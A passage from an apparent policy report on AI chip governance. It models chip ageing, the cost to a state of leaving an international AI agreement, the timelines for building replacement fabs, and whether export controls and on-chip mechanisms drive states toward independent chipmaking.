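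Chips age in three ways. They break down, they stop earning enough to justify their costs, and they fall behind the newer chips that rivals install. Breakdowns matter most to a state that only wants to keep its existing AI services running, while falling behind matters most to a state that left the agreement to win an AI race.

### Physical failure

Some of the best public data on chip failures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and attributes 148 of them to faulty H100s and 72 to the H100s' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

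The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because a reset or repair can return a faulty chip to service and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Epoch AI acknowledges that chip lifetimes are controversial but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. A yearly failure rate between zero and 9% therefore seems reasonable. At 9%, a state would still have 62% of its chips working after five years.

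But Meta could replace parts whenever it needed them. A state without foreign suppliers would also run short of fans, power supplies and networking equipment, and it would probably have to strip some servers to repair others. Failures would disrupt training more than other work, because a single fault can halt a run that links thousands of chips. A service that runs finished models can shift requests to other machines.

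### Accounting lives and economic value

Large cloud companies publish estimates of how long their servers stay useful, because they spread the purchase price over that period in their accounts. A longer estimate lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years in 2017 to six in 2024. Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened theirs from four years to six.

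The companies then began to disagree about how long servers last. In February 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers to five years, while Meta lengthened its estimate from four years to five and a half. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026).

Critics say all these lives are too long for AI hardware. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, believes companies replace it every two to three years. According to National Law Review, he estimated that using this shorter cycle could reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. Nvidia replied that its customers base lives of four to six years on how long they have actually used its chips.

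Another critic, quoted in Fortune (2025), put the chips' economic life at only one to two years because Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every 18 to 24 months. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument by the investment manager Chris Brightman. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute, since cloud companies and Nvidia benefit from long chip lives and Burry had bet against Nvidia.

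Most of this dispute concerns whether owners will recover what they spent on the chips. Brightman considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers yearly depreciation, operating costs and the cost of capital. A state that has left an agreement has already paid for its chips and may be unable to buy better ones, so it would have reason to keep running them as long as their work is worth more than the electricity and upkeep.

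Those running costs are low compared with the purchase price. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. Running one H100 for a year would take about 12,000 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $1,000, or 4% of Epoch AI's $25,000 figure for the chip's price.

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia's A100, for example, uses about 1.8 times as much power as the newer H100 for the same amount of calculation. A cloud company that is short of power may therefore scrap working chips to make room for better ones. A state under a supply cut-off can't replace its chips this way unless it makes better ones itself, and even Huawei's 950 is slower than an H100.

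Rental prices also suggest that chips keep their value while computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an accelerator rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. That figure covers the whole market, so it does not show that older chips became more expensive. But the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI opened in 2024, which would be unlikely if chips had an economic life of only one or two years.

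The critic quoted in Fortune objects that investors are subsidising this demand, so it could collapse if they stopped. A collapse would make old chips less valuable to a cloud company, but it would matter less to a government that wanted them for its own purposes.

The buildings that house the chips last even longer. In October 2026 Microsoft extended the accounting life of its offices and data centres from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. A state that replaced its chips could therefore put the new ones in its existing buildings, if the buildings could meet the new chips' power and cooling needs.

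### Falling behind newer chips

A state can lose its standing in AI even if it keeps all its machines. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan were once prominent in supercomputing, but other countries have since built much more, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the three now have only a marginal role in AI supercomputing.

New chips soon make up most of the world's AI computing power because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of the year. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were already running in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that one new chip, the B300, had come to provide most of the computing power Nvidia was selling.

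More recent figures suggest slightly slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter, as opposed to the total stock, grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, the stock will grow from 20 million to about 53 million, a factor of 2.7. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's annual growth will gradually approach a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may just reflect sales slowing temporarily before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

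These figures make it possible to estimate the share of world computing power that a state would have t years after its last delivery:

s(t) = s0 × ((1 − f)/g)^t

Here s0 is the state's share when deliveries stop, f is the fraction of its chips that fail each year, and g is the factor by which the world's stock grows each year. Each year the state's stock is multiplied by (1 − f) and the world's stock by g, so the state's share is multiplied by (1 − f)/g. The formula assumes that f and g stay constant and that the state gets no new chips of any kind.

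Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The following table uses 5% as the starting share of an imaginary state that has no fabs:

| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Yearly chip failures | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | None | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.19% |
| 3 times | 9% | 1.5% | 0.46% | 0.14% |
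| 2.5 times | None | 2.0% | 0.80% | 0.32% |
| 2.5 times | 9% | 1.8% | 0.66% | 0.24% |

Growth elsewhere reduces the state's share of the world's chips far more than chip failures do. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the state's share halves about every nine months even if none of its chips fail. The starting share matters little. Epoch AI's 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, but a state that began with 10% would reach each level in the table only about nine months later.

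A chip-producing state could add its own output, but at this rate of growth, a state with 1 million H100-equivalents would have to add 1.5 million in the first year to keep its share. That is considerably more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026.

Peak speed may also understate how quickly old chips fall behind at some kinds of work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a state with 5% of the world's agent capacity would fall to 1.1% in one year if its own capacity stayed the same.

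A falling share does not reduce what the state can do in absolute terms. A cluster that could train a particular model when the state left can still train it three years later, if enough of its chips still work.

### Opposite effects on the two exit costs

Ageing strengthens a supply cut-off but weakens a switch-off. Suppose a state has 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the world's stock grows 2.5 times a year, and no chips fail. If the state kept receiving new chips, it would keep its 5% share. The table shows what happens if deliveries stop, and what a switch-off could still take from the state if all its chips were governed:

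| Years since the last delivery | Computing power the state lacks because of the cut-off | Share of world computing power a switch-off could still remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5% |
| 1 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.3 million | 0.80% |
| 3 | 14.6 million | 0.32% |

After three years without deliveries, the computing power the state has missed out on is more than 14 times what it owns. Switching off the state's chips does the most damage immediately after a delivery. Three years later, it would still disable all of them, but by then they would be a small part of the world's computing power.

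The best time to leave therefore differs between the two mechanisms. If the only penalty is a supply cut-off, a state gains most by leaving just after a large delivery, because it can then use the new chips for years. If the only penalty is a switch-off, it gains most by leaving when its governed chips are old and due for replacement. An agreement that combines both would take away the chips the state has and those it would have received, so the state would gain less by timing its exit.

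Other members also need to choose the order of these penalties carefully. Suppose they stop deliveries to a state that has broken a minor rule but has not left. Each year without new governed chips reduces what the state would lose if its chips were later switched off. If the dispute lasts long enough, the members may lose much of their power to deter the state from leaving.

A state could also bring this about deliberately by ordering fewer governed chips for a few years before it left. It would have less computing power in the meantime, unless it had another source. A sudden fall in orders could therefore give the other members some warning, although a budget cut might also cause one.

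### Agreements that slow chip production

An agreement meant to slow AI development might limit how many chips its members make. This would keep old chips competitive, so a state would lose less from a supply cut-off. Even without a limit, growth in chip production may slow. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly afterwards.

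The next table also starts from the end of 2025 and follows a state that begins with 5% of the world's computing power, gets no new chips and loses none to failure. The second row combines flat spending with Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year.

| What happens in the rest of the world | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock grows 2.5 times a year | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
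| Spending on chips stays flat, but chips keep improving | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The computing power sold each year stays flat | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Nobody gets new chips | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the computing power sold each year stayed flat, the state's share after three years would be about five times as large as under rapid growth. If the agreement stopped production altogether, cutting off the state's supply would not change its share, because states that stayed in would get no new chips either. Chip failures would not change this as long as every state's chips failed at the same rate.

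Slower growth would make a switch-off a stronger penalty, because governed chips would remain a large part of the world's computing power for longer and a state would lose more if they stopped working. An agreement that slows production should therefore rely more on operating licences than on export controls. But off-switches are still being researched, so an agreement that slowed production in the next few years would have to rely mainly on export controls, even though the slowdown would make them a weaker penalty.

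What matters is the growth rate after the state leaves, which may differ from the rate under the agreement. The remaining members could raise or abolish their production limits in response to a withdrawal. If they threatened this in advance, a supply cut-off would become a stronger deterrent again. However, they would need time to increase production, and some might hesitate to abandon limits they had adopted for their own safety.

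### Chips made before the agreement

Every accelerator in use today is ungoverned, so a switch-off could affect it only if its owner allowed someone to retrofit it.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. They would set the threshold for registration fairly low because a registry is cheap to maintain. If weaker chips later proved more dangerous than expected, inspectors would know where to find them. Inspectors would also visit registered sites at random to check that the owners still had their chips and had not combined them into powerful unregistered clusters. If this proved inadequate, states could agree to reduce the maximum size of ungoverned clusters.

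Aarne and Petrie think such a census could easily find most of the chips, because fairly few multinational companies own the vast majority. Epoch AI's figures support this, since five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Proving that no chips are missing would be harder. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records and that states may refuse to include chips held in sensitive military data centres. Even a state that was telling the truth would also have to convince its rivals that it had no large hidden stock.

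Registration gives other members a better idea of which chips a state would keep if it left, but it does not let them disable those chips. Retrofitting could, and Aarne and Petrie hope that manufacturers could recall some of the registered chips to add the mechanism. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so a retrofit would presumably have to enclose the chip together with a separate security processor. A state considering leaving would have a reason to keep its best chips out of such a programme.

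Retrofitting should start with the newest chips. Based on Epoch AI's growth figures, about two thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year, and another quarter in 2024. Retrofitting only the chips from those two years would cover about nine tenths of the total, but the remaining tenth would still amount to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A forbidden training run that needed 100,000 H100s would take only about 6% of that remainder. Barnett similarly argues that untracked chips could be a small share of the world's computing power and still be enough for a large training run.

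Ungoverned chips also become less important as governed chips outnumber them, but only if production continues. Suppose an agreement had begun at the end of 2025, every new chip had carried the mechanism, and nobody had retrofitted the old ones. If the world's stock of computing power then grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the old chips would provide less than 3% of it after four years. If the computing power sold each year instead stayed at its 2025 level, they would still provide 27%.

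## How long does it take to produce replacement chips?

A state that already makes accelerators could probably produce its first ungoverned chips five to nine months after leaving an agreement. A state that knows how to run a fab but has to build one first needs about three to five years to reach full production. A state without that knowledge would probably need more than a decade.

In the invented example, States B and C could make ungoverned chips from the day they left the agreement. With these delays included, replacing their chips would take longer.

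### Switching a running accelerator line

A production line that makes governed accelerators already has the machines, staff and materials to make ungoverned ones. To switch production, the state needs a design without the agreement's mechanism and a new set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of a chip. It then has to process the wafers and package the chips.

How long the redesign takes depends on where the mechanism is. If it is a separate security chip in the same package, engineers may be able to leave it out and keep the accelerator die unchanged. A design like Petrie's would take much longer to change, unless the state had kept a pre-agreement design it could return to.

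The state also needs somewhere to make the masks. Some fabs have their own mask shop, and TSMC's proposed Texas plant would include one, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. A state that buys its masks abroad might be unable to get them if foreign supply is cut off.

J.P. Morgan estimates that wafer processing and packaging together take four to five months at TSMC and about eight at SMIC. If new masks take another month, a state with a stored design would wait between five and nine months. Extra money would shorten this only slightly, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence. A fab can move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue, but not all of them.

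A state could also start making replacement chips before it leaves the agreement. Finke proposes a four-month notice period, so a state with TSMC's speed and a finished set of masks could start processing wafers for ungoverned chips on the day it gave notice and have the chips soon after its withdrawal took effect. This would be a breach if the agreement covered unfinished wafers, because the state's obligations last until the notice period ends.

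### Converting or expanding a fab that makes other chips

Phone and ordinary server processors use many of the same manufacturing processes as accelerators, so a state can switch some of their production lines to accelerators. TSMC regularly moves capacity between products. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company was converting 5 nm tools to support 3 nm production and sharing capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes.

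If the state has an accelerator design for the process that the fab already runs, converting the fab takes little longer than switching a line that already makes accelerators, but the state gives up the phone or server chips the fab would have made. If the design was for another company's process, engineers have to adapt it and make test chips first.

Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that moving to a new manufacturing partner takes about five years, from learning its technology to reaching high output. He was answering an analyst's question about customers moving to Samsung and Intel, so he had a commercial reason to make switching sound slow. His estimate also includes the time needed to prepare new capacity. A government that took over existing capacity and accepted poor yields could probably make the switch faster.

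Memory and packaging may delay a conversion longer than wafer production does. Phone processors don't use high-bandwidth memory or the packaging that joins that memory to an accelerator, so a state that converts a phone-chip line to make accelerators may be unable to finish the dies it produces. Packaging is scarce even at TSMC. But memory makers with existing fabs can sometimes expand quickly, as the forecasts for CXMT suggest.

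A state can also expand a fab by installing more machines in a finished building, and TSMC's second Arizona fab shows roughly how long this takes. Chen reported that TSMC would begin moving equipment in during the fourth quarter of 2026. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that the work was under way by mid-October and that TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. So even an experienced company, using a process it already runs elsewhere, needs nine months to a year to get from the first machines to volume production.

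### Building a new fab

Wei's rule of thumb is that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, which means raising its yield and output to the planned level. Building times also vary by country. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, analysed 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and calculated the average time from the start of construction to the start of production:

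| Region | Average time |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
| China | 701 days |
| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

The average for all 635 fabs was 682 days, or slightly less than two years. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when China averaged 675 and Taiwan 642. Foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the large advanced fabs in China, so its speed does not necessarily reflect Chinese expertise.

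VerWey's figures exclude the time needed for permits. Estimates from Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, include permits and design. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz gave totals of 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe. He gave about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan, but only up to the handover of the building, which may still need much of its equipment.

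Permits and working hours explain part of the American delay. Builders in the United States do not work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. A government that thought its security depended on a fab could waive permits and pay for night shifts, so it could probably build one in less than 38 months. Blaschitz attributes much of the rest of the delay to experience, which a government cannot mandate. He said Taiwanese construction drawings contain half the detail of Western ones because the builders do the same work every day.

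Once the building is finished, the machines have to be installed. A large fab holds about 2,000 of them, each with an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections. An EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to ASML figures cited by VerWey. All these construction times assume that suppliers deliver. If a state cannot make its own machines and its supply is cut off, machines it orders after leaving the agreement might never arrive.

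Two current projects in Texas have very different schedules. TSMC proposes to begin construction in 2027, buy most of its tools in 2030, start commercial production in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032. Wei has said that TSMC's schedules depend on the market, so this may not be the fastest it could manage. Musk's Terafab is more ambitious. According to Observer, it aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, less than three years after Musk announced the project. No company new to running advanced fabs has shown that it can meet such a schedule.

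### TSMC's first Arizona fab

TSMC took about four and a half years to get from announcing its first Arizona fab to producing chips there in volume.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces a 5 nm fab for 20,000 wafers a month, with construction from 2021 and production from 2024 |
| April 2021 | The first engineers hired for the fab arrive in Taiwan for training |
| July 2021 | With construction under way, TSMC's chairman promises mass production in the first quarter of 2024 |
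| December 2022 | TSMC announces a second fab and raises its planned investment from $12 billion to $40 billion |
| 2023 | TSMC postpones the first fab to 2025 because of labour problems, then reaches an accord with construction unions |
| April 2024 | TSMC announces a third fab, and the US government offers up to $6.6 billion in grants |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | High-volume production begins, using a 4 nm process |
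| July 2026 | The fab is still increasing its output |

The original plan comes from TSMC (2020), and the investment figures come from TSMC's account of the project. The training date and the 2024 target come from an unofficial copy of a news story relaying a Nikkei Asia report, *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021). The Fortune article *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) describes the postponement.

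TSMC started production about nine months later than its chairman had promised in 2021. Its annual report for 2024 describes the start as "earlier than scheduled", which is true of the revised target. NIST, a US government agency, gave that target as the first half of 2025.

Construction and first production took about three and a half years, around a year longer than VerWey's average for American fabs in the 2010s and roughly twice as long as Exyte's Taiwanese example. Labour problems on the building site caused the delay. The chipmaking went well, and TSMC says the fab's yield is comparable to yields at its fabs in Taiwan.

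TSMC also had advantages that a state leaving an agreement might not have. It brought a working process from Taiwan, its suppliers were willing to sell, and it could send its wafers back to Taiwan for packaging. A state that followed the same schedule without foreign packaging would have processors after four and a half years but no accelerators.

### Learning the process

A state that builds a fab without knowing how to run it also has to develop the manufacturing process. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and ramp it up. He was talking about A14, TSMC's next major process. Chipmakers normally begin with small trial volumes, called risk production, and increase output once they have refined the process. A14 should enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

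A newcomer could aim for an older process that others have shown to be possible, but it would still have to work out how to run it. SMIC's experience suggests that this is slow. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, SMIC reached volume production of 7 nm chips in 2023, five years after TSMC, four after Samsung and two after Intel. SMIC was founded in 2000, and foreign companies supplied its tools. A state that began with no chip industry and no foreign suppliers would presumably take longer than SMIC's 23 years, unless it could hire experienced engineers or copy a process.

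Even TSMC cannot easily move its processes. It introduces its newest ones in Taiwan because the fab has to work closely with the research teams there, and it takes them abroad only later.

Poor process knowledge lowers yields more for accelerators than for most other chips, because accelerator dies are large. If a newcomer's yield for phone processors were 30%, instead of the 70% in Epoch AI's illustration, the same formula would give about 3% for a 400 mm² die and less than 0.1% for an 800 mm² die. The newcomer could make phone processors at a high cost, but almost no large accelerators. Designers can rescue some faulty dies by disabling the defective parts, and they can use smaller dies, as Huawei did, but neither would make up for a yield that low.

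### Preparing before leaving

A member state can do much of the slow work while it is still in the agreement.

A state could construct a fab building and leave it empty. VerWey estimates that the building accounts for 20% to 40% of a new fab's capital cost, and in TSMC's Texas proposal it is $8.6 billion of $22.6 billion. A state could therefore finish construction, the longest step, for well under half the price of a fab. If it also had the machines and knew the process, then judging by the second Arizona fab, it could begin volume production within about a year instead of three. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the purpose of an empty building, because it could also be an ordinary reserve for commercial growth.

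A state that expects to lose its suppliers could stockpile chipmaking tools. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Some companies in the network could import machines that others could not, and buyers could have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them to any fab later. The report also describes Chinese toolmakers setting up their machines beside foreign ones and running the same experiments on both to learn from the results. Patel and his coauthors wanted tighter export controls, so they had a reason to stress evasion, but the purchases show that a state can stockpile tools on a large scale.

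Staff training also has to start early. TSMC sent its first Arizona engineers for training three and a half years before volume production. If an agreement encouraged trade among its members, a state could train its engineers in other members' fabs and bring them home before leaving the agreement.

Designs and masks for an ungoverned chip take up little space and would be easier to hide than a building. A stockpile of memory would also help, as it did for Huawei after the US controls of December 2024. But these preparations cost money, and tools and designs become outdated if the state waits too long.

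### A worked timeline

The three invented states can now leave under more realistic conditions. Each starts with 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of a world total of 20 million, and loses them all to a switch-off. State A is an importer with no fabs, State B is a partial producer that makes 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, and State C is an established producer that makes 1 million. The timeline makes these further assumptions:

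- States B and C have kept older designs and need six months to switch their lines.
- State A starts building a fab when it leaves, but it has no process knowledge and makes no usable accelerators within five years.
- State B also starts building a fab, with a capacity of 400,000 a year. It knows the process and can get the tools. Production begins after three years and rises steadily to full capacity over the next two.
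- State C does not expand.
- Each year, 5% of the chips that a state had at the start of the year fail.
- All materials and spare parts remain available.

If S is a state's stock at the start of a year and P is its production during the year, its stock at the end is 0.95 × S + P. This gives the following totals in H100-equivalents:

| Time after leaving | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
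| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 years | 0 | 480,000 | 2.4 million |
| 5 years | 0 | 1.2 million | 4.1 million |

State C gets back to 1 million chips after about a year and a half, and State B after about four and a half years. If the agreement could cut off supplies but not switch off chips, each state would also still have 950,000 of its old chips after one year, 860,000 after three and 770,000 after five. Until some time in the fifth year, State A would then have more computing power than State B's new chips alone provide.

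The switching delay matters most to a state that left the agreement to train one forbidden model. If training the model requires 100,000 H100s, State B could start after a year rather than six months, and State C after about seven months rather than five weeks. Other states would have about six more months to respond in either case.

A state that has regained its old total still has a smaller share of the world's chips than before, because the world's stock has grown. If that stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, State C's share falls from 5% to 0.8% after three years, although it owns more than twice as many chips as when it left. If the world instead adds 13 million H100-equivalents each year, about what it added in 2025, and chips fail everywhere at the same rate, State C's share is 4.4% after three years and returns to 5% in the fourth.

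### Which assumptions matter most?

State C's result depends most on whether its fabs keep running. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala thought that if the United States blocked all equipment and servicing with any American content, China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months. If State C's fabs stopped after six months, just as the first ungoverned chips were due, the state would have almost no chips after five years instead of 4.1 million. With one year of supplies, it would make 500,000 chips and still have about 410,000 of them after five years.

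The six-month estimate may be too pessimistic for a state that has prepared. It dates from 2024, and Chinese companies have since bought more foreign tools and developed more of their own. But the range is so wide that a producer's stock of spare parts could affect its exit cost more than the size of its fabs.

State B's result depends more on preparation. If it had finished the new building and bought the tools before leaving, so that production began after one year instead of three, it would have 880,000 H100-equivalents after three years and 2 million after five. It would return to 1 million in a little over three years instead of four and a half.

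The failure rate makes much less difference. If no chips failed, State C would have 4.5 million after five years, compared with 3.8 million if 9% failed each year.

A long redesign would matter more. If State C had no older design and needed an extra year to remove the mechanism, it would have 1.5 million after three years instead of 2.4 million. AI tools for chip design might save part of that year, but wafers would still take as long to move through the fab. The tools might help State A more, since its main problem is a lack of engineering knowledge, but it would have to run them on rented or ungoverned computers because the switch-off would have disabled its own accelerators.

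## Do hardware controls push leading states to build independent fabs?

Critics often argue that hardware controls on AI chips would defeat themselves, because a state that cannot trust its supply of computing power will build its own fabs, which will lower its exit cost. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that on-chip mechanisms would give rival countries another reason to develop "an alternative computing ecosystem". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that denying a state computing power could eventually lead to "decoupling", in which rivals have separate supply chains and chips become a weaker means of governing AI.

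There is fairly good evidence that controls make a state want its own fabs, but much less that the state ends up with more of them.

### Wanting fabs and getting them

The claim is that a state under a hardware control will eventually have more independent fab capacity than it would have had without the control. Capacity is independent if it keeps running when other states stop cooperating. A fab that opens after a control begins does not prove the claim, because the state may have planned to build it anyway.

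A control can increase what a state invests in fabs, but it can also make that investment less productive if it blocks the sale of chipmaking tools. The net effect is:

capacity with the control ÷ capacity without it = (1 + a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the extra investment that the control provokes, as a fraction of what the state would have invested anyway, and b is the fraction of output that each unit of investment loses because the state has worse tools. If a control raises investment by 50% but worse tools cut the output of each unit by 40%, the state has 10% less capacity than it would have had without the control. The control would backfire only if investment rose by more than two thirds. This may change over time, since b falls if the state learns to make good tools.

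Most of the evidence comes from US controls on China, which have restricted both accelerators and chipmaking tools since October 2022. A lock on finished chips alone would not restrict access to tools, so b would be zero and any extra investment would mean more fabs. Such a lock could therefore speed up fab construction even if the US controls have slowed it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict tool sales, so its effect should be closer to that of the US controls.

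### China's chip policy before and after the US controls

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | China sets up a national chip investment fund, which raises about 139 billion yuan |
| May 2015 | Beijing publishes Made in China 2025, a plan to replace imports in advanced industries |
| May 2019 | The United States restricts sales to Huawei |
| October 2019 | China starts a second chip fund of about 204 billion yuan |
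| 2020 | New US rules stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| May 2024 | China starts a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan |
| April to July 2025 | The United States restricts Nvidia's H20 and then allows sales again |
| 31 July 2025 | China's internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 |
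| August to November 2025 | Beijing tells companies and state-funded data centres to avoid certain foreign chips |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China |
| Late 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200s |

China was trying to replace foreign chips at least five years before the United States restricted Huawei. The best-known target of Made in China 2025 was for the country to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials by 2025. According to *Chips and Consequences*, Chinese production capacity in some chip market segments grew more than four times as fast as world demand between 2015 and 2023. About half of that period came before the Huawei restrictions.

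The size of the national funds is only weak evidence that the controls increased China's effort. Each fund was larger than the last, but the funds grew no faster than China's economy until after the 2022 controls, and then only slightly faster. The 2014 fund equalled about 0.22% of China's economic output that year, the 2019 fund about 0.21% and the 2024 fund about 0.26%. These funds are only part of China's support for chipmaking, which also includes tax breaks, state bank loans and money from local governments.

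Huawei's behaviour is better evidence. TSMC made its best chips until 2020, although Beijing had been subsidising domestic fabs for six years. After US rules ended that arrangement, Huawei became a leading customer for SMIC's most advanced processes and began supporting new fabs. It still obtained TSMC dies through a shell company when it could, which suggests it would have stayed with TSMC if the rules had allowed. The controls gave China's fabs a large customer, which subsidies had not done.

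Official policy also seems to have changed after the first major controls. Table.Media's *How China's export controls are changing in the context of strategic adjustments* dates China's turn towards "de-risking" to 2019 and 2020. It describes COVID-19 as the immediate trigger but gives more weight to a worsening international climate and the growing use of economic pressure by Western countries, mainly the United States.

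An earlier US restriction led to a more direct substitution. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. China's National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator instead, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in 2018, about three years later than planned. But the university only had to replace a chip design for one government machine, which is much easier than replacing a fab.

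### The H20 and the H200

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 is the closest example of how a state reacts to hardware locks rather than trade restrictions. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington had agreed to allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 had either.

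The regulator was therefore reacting to a mechanism that Congress was discussing but the chip apparently lacked. Over the following months, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20 and told the largest internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. They also reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Beijing did not publish these orders, so their exact scope is uncertain.

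Fear of backdoors may not have been the main reason. Huawei was already shipping hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, and Beijing may have wanted to guarantee it customers. Chinese officials may also have resented US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's remark in a television interview that selling weaker chips would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Or they may have been holding out for a better chip.

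A government that only wanted a better chip should have been satisfied with the much more powerful H200, but few H200s seem to have reached China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August 2026 statement in which Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October and has since stopped selling licensed H200s. Even if all that money had come from H200s, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would have bought only about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of Huawei's estimated 2026 output in H100-equivalents.

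However, conflicting American and Chinese rules also held back H200 sales, so the low figures do not measure how much Beijing wanted to avoid the chips. Beijing's orders could not immediately increase the supply of Chinese chips, because Huawei was already selling all it could make. The orders would affect fab construction more slowly, by assuring chipmakers of domestic buyers and so making new fabs less risky to build.

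### The Chip Security Act and China's response

The US Chip Security Act would require the kind of tracking that the Chinese regulator complained about. Transformer reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 and that it does not specify how manufacturers should track their chips. Eastland describes the bill's main provision as requiring advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism.

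According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information that their chips had reached prohibited users, and the Commerce Department to study additional safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. None of these provisions requires an off-switch, but a foreign buyer might worry that the study would recommend one or that Congress would add one later.

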